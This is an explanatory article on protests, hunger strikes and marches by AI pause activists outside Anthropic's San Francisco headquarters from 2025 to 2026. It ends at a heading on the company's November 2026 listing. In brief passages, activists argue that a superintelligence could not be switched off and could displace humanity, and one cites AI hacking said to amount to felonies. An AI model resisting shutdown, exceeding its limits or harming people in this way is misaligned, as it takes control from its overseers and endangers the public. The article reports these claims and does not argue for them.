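# Protests, hunger strikes and direct actions against Anthropic by AI pause activists

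## Who are the activists, and why does Anthropic attract them?

Since September 2025, activists who want the leading AI companies to pause or end their most advanced work have protested at Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street in San Francisco. They have fasted outside the building, marched to it and blocked its doors. A second hunger strike was under way in early December 2026.

Former employees of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. The company makes Claude, a series of large language models, and is one of a handful of firms that build frontier models, which are at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form for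 a company of its size, and its charter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic kept this structure when it listed its shares in November 2026.

Anthropic also has a reputation for caution. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, citing the need for more safety testing and a wish to avoid setting off an AI race. The protesters share the company's stated view that advanced AI is a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future.

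### The argument for a pause

The activists' argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies are trying to build. Stop AI, one of the protest groups, defines AGI in its proposal to governments as a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person in every field. Current models already pick up skills that nobody specifically programmed into them, and AI research is another skill they could learn. A system that does AI research better than the best human researchers can design and train a more capable successor, which can then do the same. The activists fear that this loop, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), would quickly lead to superintelligence, a system that far outperforms all of humanity.

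Stop AI believes that people could not switch off a superintelligence once it was built. Nobody can run an experiment beforehand to show that it would never want something incompatible with human survival, because the experiment would require building one. Humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and the group expects a superintelligence to do the same to humanity. Michaël Trazzi, who organises marches on the AI companies, told local reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race", Futurism reported. He added that the heads of the labs say the same.

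The activists want to halt the training of more powerful frontier models, for a time or until developers meet stated safety conditions. Much of their argument depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Without RSI, people would probably have time to find the faults of one generation of models before the next arrived. If RSI is possible, a halt has to come before it starts, which is why the activists want one now.

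The activists disagree about how likely the disaster is. In October 2024 a Stop AI press release put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser of the group defended this as a claim about the long run, arguing that complex machinery that interacts with the world eventually fails in ways nobody modelled, and that over a long enough period an AGI's failures would add up to something lethal. The same organiser thought the idea of AGI within a year made no sense, and admitted that the release had wrongly combined figures from two expert surveys (14% and 30%) into one range. A reader replied that only a fringe, even among experts who worry about AI, would accept 99%, which the much lower survey figures tend to support.

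Stop AI has shared a headline on Bluesky in which Anthropic's chief executive gives 25% odds of AI going "really, really badly". Anyone who takes that estimate seriously and thinks a pause would work has reason enough to ask for one, even without believing the odds are anywhere near 99%.

Whether a pause would work is a harder question. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers were coming to think they might soon need to slow down, but that no single lab could risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the players would do better if everyone held back, yet each gains by pressing on, whatever the others do. A conditional pause is meant to address this problem. A lab publicly promises to pause if every other major lab credibly does the same, so it gives up nothing until its rivals join in, though much depends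 on what counts as credible.

### The groups

Four organisations recur in accounts of the protests, and their names invite confusion.

| Group | Origin | Aim | Tactics it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Utrecht, May 2023; founder Joep Meindertsma | A global halt to frontier development, by treaty, until it is safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Separate American organisation under Holly Elmore | A pause | Lawful protest and lobbying |
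| Stop AI | San Francisco Bay Area, 2024; founders Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | A permanent ban on AGI | Non-violent civil disobedience, including blockades |
| Stop the AI Race | Michaël Trazzi's campaign; first march on Anthropic in March 2026 | A conditional pause | Peaceful marches |

Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI two months after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, as Sharon Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

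PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would cover all member states of the United Nations and set up an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and the release of finished models. Nobody could train a general system beyond the level of GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. The proposal draws that line at 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, or expected abilities above GPT-4's. Inspectors would look for cheating by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal. If the safety problem turns out to have no solution, the halt would never end, so the proposed pause could amount to a ban.

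In 2024 PauseAI wanted individual countries, particularly the United States, to pause at once, though it argued that only a global pause could last. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes now rule out demanding a unilateral pause and ask only for a binding treaty. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and Meindertsma sits on its board. Da Rui and Fournes see the group's job as giving politicians a reason to act. They describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, protests mainly show officials how many voters care. PauseAI is small for a group that wants a treaty among all the world's governments. By its leaders' account, it has spent less than $600,000 in three years, has an organised presence in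 more than 15 countries and brought 300 people onto the streets of London.

PauseAI's rules follow from its strategy. Its code of conduct requires protesters to pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression and to comply with local, regional and national law. The group does not oppose AI as such. It lets members use AI tools in their campaigning and warns them against "purity spirals".

PauseAI US is now separate from PauseAI, the international body. It is run by Elmore, who lives in Berkeley and has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard. PauseAI once listed her on its website among the heads of its national chapters, but it has since formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, which Da Rui and Fournes call "a distinct entity" with its own leadership and approach. The announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, cites attacks on people's character, which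 PauseAI considers contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. It does not cite lawbreaking, and PauseAI US also commits itself to nonviolence and to following the law. Some readers welcomed the break. Others found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, and one argued that harsh moral judgments of AI researchers make it easier for milder critics to speak. In news reports about events in San Francisco, "Pause AI" may mean either organisation, and a statement by one does not bind the other.

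Stop AI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, had both taken part in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* gives a similar account from PauseAI, in which its leaders did not allow illegal direct action, so the two men founded a group that did. Direct action, such as a blockade, pressures the target itself instead of working through elections or officials. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces the approach to Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for civil disobedience, which is open, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept the risk of arrest.

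Stop AI also has a more drastic aim. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, shut down the companies or divisions that make them, and permanently ban their development. Its proposal would also ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and set up a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The proposal suggests an eventual training limit of 10^12 operations for anything that uses a neural network. It justifies this by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations per second, but this compares a total number of operations with a speed. An ordinary graphics card can perform 10^12 operations in about a second or less, so the limit would rule out nearly every neural network in practical use.

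Stop AI's plan for winning a ban relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that peaceful movements very often succeed once 3.5% of a population takes an active part. In the United States, that means roughly 12 million people. The research covered campaigns to overthrow governments, and it is unclear how far it applies to banning a technology. Stop AI offers the figure only as a sign of what peaceful protest can do. The group intends its blockades to attract more participants. An organiser wrote in 2024 that members would sit down at OpenAI's gate, accept arrest, return when released, and repeat this until a court ordered their detention. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They hoped that if a jury accepted this defence, they could keep blocking the doors of AI companies without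 fear of conviction. By February 2025, police had arrested three members at OpenAI, including Reichstadter.

Stop AI forbids violence, and its worst crisis came over that rule. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He disappeared days later. Fearing that he might attack OpenAI's staff, Stop AI alerted the authorities and the AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders, including Reichstadter, in 2025, and that five people led it jointly by April 2026. Reichstadter's actions are therefore not necessarily Stop AI's. When someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack. The suspect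 had posted in both groups' online forums, but both denied that he had ever been a member. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts "morally wrong".

Stop the AI Race has a narrower aim than any of these. Trazzi's campaign asks the head of each major lab for a conditional pause, and at least in its first San Francisco march, it asked for nothing else. Robin Sloan, a writer who joined one of the marches, said he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general but came because this one had an achievable objective. The narrow demand also lets people who would agree on little else march together. In March 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) listed PauseAI, the consumer campaign QuitGPT and several academics as part of his coalition. By September he was addressing the city as well as the companies. A later post in the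 same *Quick takes* invited people to march to City Hall and ask for an official "AI Emergency" and a local halt to frontier development.

### Why Anthropic?

Anthropic attracts activists partly because of its location. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all have offices in San Francisco, close enough together that Stop The AI Race (2026) could schedule rallies at all three on one Saturday afternoon in March, starting with Anthropic. The organisers' reasons for the march included OpenAI's weakening of its safety commitments and Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. That commitment had been part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules on which safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable.

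But the hostility began before the policy changed. Reichstadter started his fast outside 500 Howard Street in September 2025, five months before the change. In February 2025, a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement with close ties to AI safety research, and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chaired the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public purpose.

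Some activists accuse Anthropic of safety-washing, or using a reputation for safety to make dangerous work acceptable. Yet Anthropic has probably done more than its rivals to spread the warning that the protesters are acting on. Its chief executive gives odds of catastrophe that would alarm most people, and the company has said publicly that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. But it continues to train frontier models. Its defenders say a responsible lab must do so while others race. The protesters share the company's fear but conclude that a responsible lab would stop.

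## What happened in the hunger strike of September 2025?

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters and began a hunger strike. The board read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to UnHerd. In a letter, he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing advanced AI or to meet him and explain why not. He ended the fast after 30 days without getting the meeting.

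The start date can look like either 31 August or 1 September. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that he ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of 31 August and set up outside the building the next day. He numbered the days on his board from 1 September, his first full day without food. Some reporters counted a day behind him. SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* called Tuesday, 9 September, the eighth day, but it was the ninth by his board.

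### Who is Guido Reichstadter?

Reichstadter was 45, a father of two who had owned a jewellery business in Florida. He recalled in Democracy Now!'s *Meet the Ex-Marine Who Scaled D.C. Bridge to Protest Iran War* that he grew up in a conservative evangelical household and joined the Marines straight from high school. At university he learned about the history of American interventions abroad and turned against them. In 2003, as a reservist, he refused to deploy to Iraq and told the Marines they could release him or jail him.

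In his later protests, he again acted alone and accepted the consequences. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to make her declare a climate emergency. That June he climbed the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion, and stayed for about a day. He climbed the bridge again in May 2026 to protest the war on Iran and the AI race, and stayed for five nights.

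He had worried about AI for much longer. He first heard of AGI around 2000, while studying mathematics and physics, when, he says, everyone thought it might be hundreds of years away. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 convinced him it could be close. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, reports that he put a 20-year career on hold to move to the city and warn people. Zhou dates the move to 2022, but Reichstadter told Democracy Now! that he moved in 2024, and UnHerd also gives 2024.

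When he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic, he was still facing charges over Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI. It is unclear whether he still belonged to the group. UnHerd reports that he had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) introduced him in September as its founder. He still held its views, and restated its case for a permanent ban in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, a set of quotations from a video interview.

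### Why he chose Anthropic

In his public statement, he explained why he saw an emergency more fully than why he chose Anthropic. *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI, reproduces the statement in full. He wrote that AI companies were already harming society and that experts were warning of far worse. He called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop, repair the harm they had done, do everything in their power to end the race, and make sure the public understood the danger. He also addressed everyone else who knew of the risk: "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." Apart from Anthropic's name, almost all of the statement would have applied equally to OpenAI.

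In interviews, Reichstadter tied the protest more closely to Anthropic. He told the San Francisco Standard that the company was building something "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", along with the lives of his children and everyone else. Amodei had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, and Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that he saw no sign in its growth that the people running it were frightened. He believed that someone who admits to endangering others must either stop or justify it, an argument that a company denying the danger could have dismissed more easily.

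A commenter on the LessWrong post saw tactical reasons for choosing Anthropic, while agreeing that it was the more safety-conscious lab and that a more reckless one looked like the natural target. Stop AI had already been in trouble at OpenAI, whose guards would probably have removed a hunger striker sooner. Many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. The commenter believed that such employees and Amazon had been the two main pressures on Anthropic in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Amodei had also presented himself as the lab chief who spoke most openly about the risks, and would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly.

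The same commenter predicted that Reichstadter had a better chance of meeting the leadership at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and that strikes would follow outside other labs. Strikes did follow, at Google DeepMind in London. Anthropic's leadership never met with Reichstadter, though that alone doesn't show that OpenAI's would have been more willing.

Reichstadter also told Zhou that nobody could predict when the first AGI would arrive, and that the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers". He wanted the major powers to agree to prohibit advanced AI, but admitted that nobody knew how long an agreement would take. He thought the damage would be inevitable if the breakthrough came first, so development had to stop before the negotiations were finished. His argument, like the activists' wider case for an immediate halt, depends on the last steps toward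 AGI coming too fast for governments to react.

He told SFGATE that after a breakthrough, for example, people could use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, or AI could gradually displace humans from governments and other institutions and take the resources they need to survive. He did not want to abolish all AI. "I think great things could be done with very limited systems", he told Business Insider.

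### The letter and the days outside

Reichstadter gave his letter to the security guard in the lobby on the first day, according to the San Francisco Standard. He told Business Insider that he had delivered it to Amodei's desk, though he may have been describing the same delivery loosely. Zhou dates the delivery to 2 September. Since 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday, either date is plausible.

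In the letter, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to explain why he had the right to put society in danger. "He owes me an explanation, to my face," he told Wilkins. The San Francisco Standard reported that he planned to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, so by its account Amodei could have ended the hunger strike without stopping any of Anthropic's work.

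He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. Each day he updated the number on the chalkboard. Other signs around him warned of the risks of AI. In the second week, SFGATE's reporter found him hunched on the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him.

Most of what reporters wrote about his health came from him. After a week he told Business Insider that he was "feeling good" and that he could have kept going in 2022. On the ninth day he told Wilkins that he was "holding up okay". By then he was in ketosis, burning fat for energy because he had no food. The rollator suggests that he was weaker than these remarks imply, but reports from his first two weeks describe no medical emergency.

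He spent much of his time talking to people on the street. By day 16 he said that he had spoken to hundreds or thousands of them, and that many had told him at once that AI was going to kill everyone. This is an activist's impression of the people who stopped to talk to him, so it is weak evidence of what people in San Francisco think in general. One of his visitors was Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become worried about AI about three months earlier, after meeting him and others at a protest outside Travis Air Force Base. She was mainly concerned about jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use, and she told the San Francisco Standard that she might begin a fast of her own. Neither Zhou nor the Standard described him talking with an Anthropic employee.

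Reichstadter best explained why he thought one man's fast could matter in the day 16 interview. He cited the Birmingham campaign of 1963, in which, he said, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren marching against segregation. He credited the arrests with changing public opinion across the country and leading directly to the Civil Rights Act. But Birmingham had thousands of marchers, while Reichstadter was alone or nearly alone for most of September. He needed other people to join him, and he was impatient with those who shared his fears but stayed at home. When the conversation turned to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of superintelligence who was not on hunger strike, Reichstadter said that people can find many reasons not to do things.

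Some people who worried about AI thought he was making a mistake. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one reader wrote that the fast looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The reader argued that hunger strikes work by coercing their target or winning public attention, and that this one could not do the first and was unlikely to do the second, since AI safety was nowhere near becoming a major public issue and Anthropic wasn't the best-known company involved. The reader thought the fast would mostly impress people who already agreed, some of whom might copy it, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

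Two people did copy the hunger strike. The prediction about attention was less accurate, since Wilkins had already covered the fast in its first week, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, and larger outlets followed. Another forum reader, who had reviewed the evidence on large non-violent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, thought the movement dismissed such tactics too quickly. But that reader was very unsure whether the evidence applied to hunger strikes, and one person fasting is very different from a mass protest.

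### The fasts in London

Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the marches on the labs, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London on 5 September. He was 29, had studied AI in Paris and had worked on AI safety before turning to films and short videos about it. Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him two days later. He had left a master's course in AI there without finishing his thesis because he had decided that "the main problem is not technical". Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the fasts beforehand, but Trazzi presented his as an act of support and reused whole sentences from Reichstadter's statement. Trazzi demanded much less than Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop work whatever its rivals did. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise to pause if all the other major companies in the West and China did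 too. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that he had looked for something useful that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks.

Waite saw more contact with the industry in London than reporters described in San Francisco. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, though many others kept their eyes on the ground as they passed. Trazzi wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. Trazzi (2026) also claimed support from employees inside DeepMind in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, a post introducing his documentary about the fasts, but gave no number. The part-time researcher whom Waite met said only that the discussion was important and that he was curious about people's opinions. Trazzi stopped on 11 September, a week in, after he fainted and two doctors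 advised him to eat. Sheremet carried on. He had said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, so under that plan he would have finished by 28 September.

Two days after Trazzi stopped, a San Francisco Standard reporter listened in on a video call between Sheremet and Reichstadter. Reichstadter coached Sheremet on vitamins and electrolytes, then told him the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. By then he seems to have hoped for a response from the company's staff as well as from Amodei.

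### How it ended

Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, so the strike ended around 30 September. UnHerd reports that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded. In a parting statement quoted by UnHerd, he wrote that people with everything at stake could not stand by while a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" flourished under the protection of corrupt and inept governments. The quoted statement does not mention his health, any concession or a promise of talks. It makes more sense as a reason to change tactics than as a reason to stop protesting. He had already told Wilkins on the ninth day that people should go and lock the companies' doors.

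Some months later, UnHerd's writer found him working independently and recruiting. He said he did not need to reach everybody, only to find enough people "who are willing to push back". When Democracy Now! asked him in 2026 whether his second bridge protest had worked, he replied that success was choosing to do what was right and accepting the consequences. In March 2026 he was back outside Anthropic, as Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported, this time in a crowd that Trazzi had helped bring there.

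## How did one man's fast grow into marches past several labs?

Before Guido Reichstadter's fast, AI protesters in San Francisco mostly protested at OpenAI. There is no clear record of a group demonstration at Anthropic before September 2025. About five weeks before the fast, Stop AI (2025) called people to OpenAI's office on 3rd Street for a Friday afternoon protest under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" Its press release listed Reichstadter as a co-founder and contact, along with Sam Kirchner and Derek Allen. The group also described "other AI companies in San Francisco" as trying to build AGI.

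There is no clear record of group protests at Anthropic's offices in other cities either. The likeliest occasion was a march through King's Cross in London on 28 February 2026, since Anthropic has an office in the city, but Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) lists stops only at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The first well-documented group protest at Anthropic took place three weeks later in San Francisco, and the fasts in London influenced it as much as Reichstadter's did.

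### March 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Michaël Trazzi ended his fast outside DeepMind without getting its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise a conditional pause. But in January 2026, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would be open to one. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes him as telling a Bloomberg journalist, "I think so." Trazzi's campaign, Stop The AI Race, then organised a march to ask Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI the same question.

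In their invitation, the organisers used the companies' own words against them. Amodei had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, and OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if another lab gets closer to AGI. The organisers had no comparable statement from Musk.

The plan for Saturday 21 March gave Anthropic the most time. Marchers would gather at its office at 500 Howard Street at noon and stay for an hour and a half. They would then walk south to OpenAI for half an hour of speeches, go west to xAI for 15 minutes, and finish with a party in Dolores Park. In a later post in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi named three of the speakers: Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence; David Krueger of the advocacy group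 Evitable; and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley.

Reichstadter marched too, although the demand was weaker than his own. Trazzi hoped a promise would lead to something firmer, and thought a conditional pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it, according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). He didn't explain who would enforce it. The White House had just released a framework for national AI legislation, but the marchers addressed their demand only to the heads of the companies.

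### July 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Trazzi's campaign originally planned its second march for 27 June, again starting at Anthropic. "We're going bigger this time!" Stop The AI Race (2026) told supporters. Hassabis had replaced Musk on the list of people to address, even though Hassabis was the one who had already said he was open to the idea of a pause. Trazzi wanted a commitment, and argued that a chief executive who expects to pause has not made one.

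The march took place on Saturday 11 July and began at OpenAI. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows the crowd there with a blue banner reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE" and an orange one reading "PAUSE AI". With a police escort and a marching band, the marchers crossed the 4th Street bridge on their way to Anthropic and then went on to Google DeepMind's office. People on restaurant patios and apartment balconies filmed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting.

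Thirteen groups had signed up, with different worries. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI safety community, joked beforehand that participants would be "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". He thought a march like this had to work that way. Some signs warned of a weapon of mass destruction, while others said "Stop slop", a complaint about low-quality AI content. Marchers also raised rents, job cuts and environmental harm, Financial Express reported. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher on a safety training fellowship, told the Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough but could lead people to contact their elected representatives.

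Robin Sloan joined this march because its demand was narrow, though he would have avoided a general protest against AI. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he had been grappling with the technology for ten years and did not want to outlaw language models. The demand let him support a pause without sharing the most extreme fears. He argued that even enthusiasts accept that AI is powerful, poorly understood and very hard to plan around, and he thought this was reason enough to slow down. He also cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's frequent point that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist. If so, a pause would give up fairly little.

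Sloan found the spirit of the demand in Anthropic's own writing. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, had said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did the same and systems existed to verify it.

### One company among rivals

Reichstadter had aimed his fast at Amodei alone, and anyone walking past could see that Amodei had not met his demands. The marchers instead address three rival companies, including Anthropic, and ask each what it would do if the others acted. The company's most obvious defence is that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The marchers weaken that defence because they are not asking Anthropic to stop alone.

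Marching past several labs also takes some of the pressure off each one. Each company can wait for another to move first, and a crowd that leaves after an hour or so is easier to ignore than a man who has said he will starve until he gets a meeting. It also leaves less room for complaints about a single company, such as objections to Anthropic's decision to drop its own commitment to pause.

Trazzi blames competition more than the people who run the labs. "The problem is not the companies themselves being evil," he told the Los Angeles Times for *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). At the July march he said that the companies could not stop the race "unless other people stop". He also led the crowd in chants cursing Altman and Amodei, which fits poorly with the idea that competition has trapped both men.

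The organisers wanted the companies' own employees to march. *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post on LessWrong, answered their likely objections. It said employees would not be protesting against their employers, because the companies had already endorsed a pause in principle, and so they would be marching "in support of a shared goal". It also said that employees who feared looking like hypocrites were more credible than anyone else when asking for a slowdown, because they build the models. The post admitted that employees might face consequences at work if someone recognised them, but pointed to protections in California law. It suggested that nervous employees agree to go only if their colleagues went too. If ten people from one company came, the story would be about employees attending, not about any one of them. The marchers propose the same kind of conditional agreement for the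 labs, so that none has to take the risk alone.

The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to tell how many employees it persuaded, because reports of the July march mention people who work in AI without saying how many came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The post also warned that some of the crowd would probably shout "Quit Your Job" and worse. It asked employees to accept this as part of being in a coalition, and argued that if moderate people stayed home, only the rough slogans would be left.

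On Monday 20 July, nine days after the march, Stop the AI Race protested only at Anthropic, outside 500 Howard Street, with a large black flag bearing the group's name. The group planned to return every day until the companies met its demands. It is unclear how long the daily protests lasted. Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that activists singled out Anthropic again in November, on the day it went public.

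Hunter Glenn, who had marched on 11 July, was also outside the building on the 20th. He had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his company started using AI tools, and suspected they were the reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that the threat to jobs was real but that he worried more about the threat to civilisation. By September he was one of the campaign's organisers. Glenn is only one case, but he shows how someone with an ordinary grievance about work can end up campaigning on extinction. The LessWrong post had expressed the hope that a mixed crowd would make this possible.

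### September 2026: from the labs to City Hall

In the week before the third march, Amodei and Altman both called for government intervention to control the pace of frontier development. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) announced the march two days ahead and noted Amodei's change of position. The activists could no longer complain that the heads of these two labs refused to discuss slowing down. Trazzi now complained that the federal government had not answered them, and he asked the city to step in.

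The new route went to City Hall because the new demand was addressed to the city. On Thursday 17 September the marchers planned to rally at OpenAI at 9:00 am, reach Anthropic at 10:45 and leave for City Hall at 11:00. The schedule allowed 15 minutes at Anthropic, down from an hour and a half in March, when the march had started there. At City Hall the marchers urged Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, and the organisers wanted the city to enforce a pause on frontier development within its limits. It isn't clear how much work a local order could stop, because companies can train their models in data centres far from San Francisco.

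The marchers had a larger audience that day because it was the last day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, which had brought about 43,000 people to the streets around Anthropic's office. Amodei and Altman were both speakers. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* describes marchers chalking "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement. They called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit and push for international limits. An employee who had marched in July for a shared goal might well have found this march harder to join, although Trazzi's invitation still asked staff to come.

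That day, Reichstadter said AI systems had done things that would amount to 17 felonies if humans had done them, and that nobody had been arrested or charged, according to KTVU's *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (2026). KTVU did not report how he arrived at 17, but the organisers had cited recent hacking by AI systems as a reason for the march. "The next step is bodies in the street," he added, apparently meaning more protesters. A year earlier he had asked Amodei for a meeting, and now he wanted the authorities to act. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, thought rules already existed and companies needed to follow them.

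### How many people marched?

The day before the September march, organiser Max Blair said reining in AI would take "a groundswell of public support" and that he hoped to see many people there, according to KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). Torrez (2026), in an updated version of the report, put the crowd at about two dozen. Estimates for the earlier marches are higher but vary more.

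| March | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | "Dozens" outside Anthropic | Campbell, for local television |
| 21 March | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, on social media; Futurism gives the same figure |
| 11 July | "Low hundreds" | Sloan, who marched |
| 11 July | "Hundreds" | Hunter, who photographed the march |
| 11 July | Over 200 | The San Francisco Chronicle, as relayed by Hindustan Times |
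| 11 July | About 400 | Financial Express, without naming who counted |
| 17 September | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 17 September | "Dozens" | Africanews |

None of these reports explains how the crowds were counted. Both March figures may be right, since Campbell's describes the crowd outside Anthropic and people could have joined later. The event page is weak support for Trazzi's figure. It marks 189 people as having gone, but the page belongs to his own campaign, and the number probably reflects who registered. That number may also leave out people who registered anonymously on a second site.

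Trazzi called the March event "the biggest AI Safety protest in US History". Nobody seems to have checked this, but it is plausible given how small such protests had been. According to Future Humanism, the London march three weeks earlier drew as many as 500 people, so the claim would not hold worldwide.

The best-supported figure for July is somewhat above 200. Sloan was there and had no obvious reason to understate a crowd he admired, and his estimate fits the Chronicle's. Trazzi had expected about 200 four days earlier. The figure of 400 could still be correct, which would mean turnout had roughly doubled since March. If just over 200 came, thirteen groups and almost four months of organising had added very few people.

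The fall in turnout in September is easier to explain. Trazzi organised what he called a "rapid-response" march within days, for nine o'clock on a working Thursday, whereas the earlier marches had been on Saturday afternoons with weeks of notice. The low turnout is therefore weak evidence that support had fallen since July. It suggests that only a few dozen people were ready to march at short notice, even in a week when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace.

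## What happened when Anthropic went public in November 2026?

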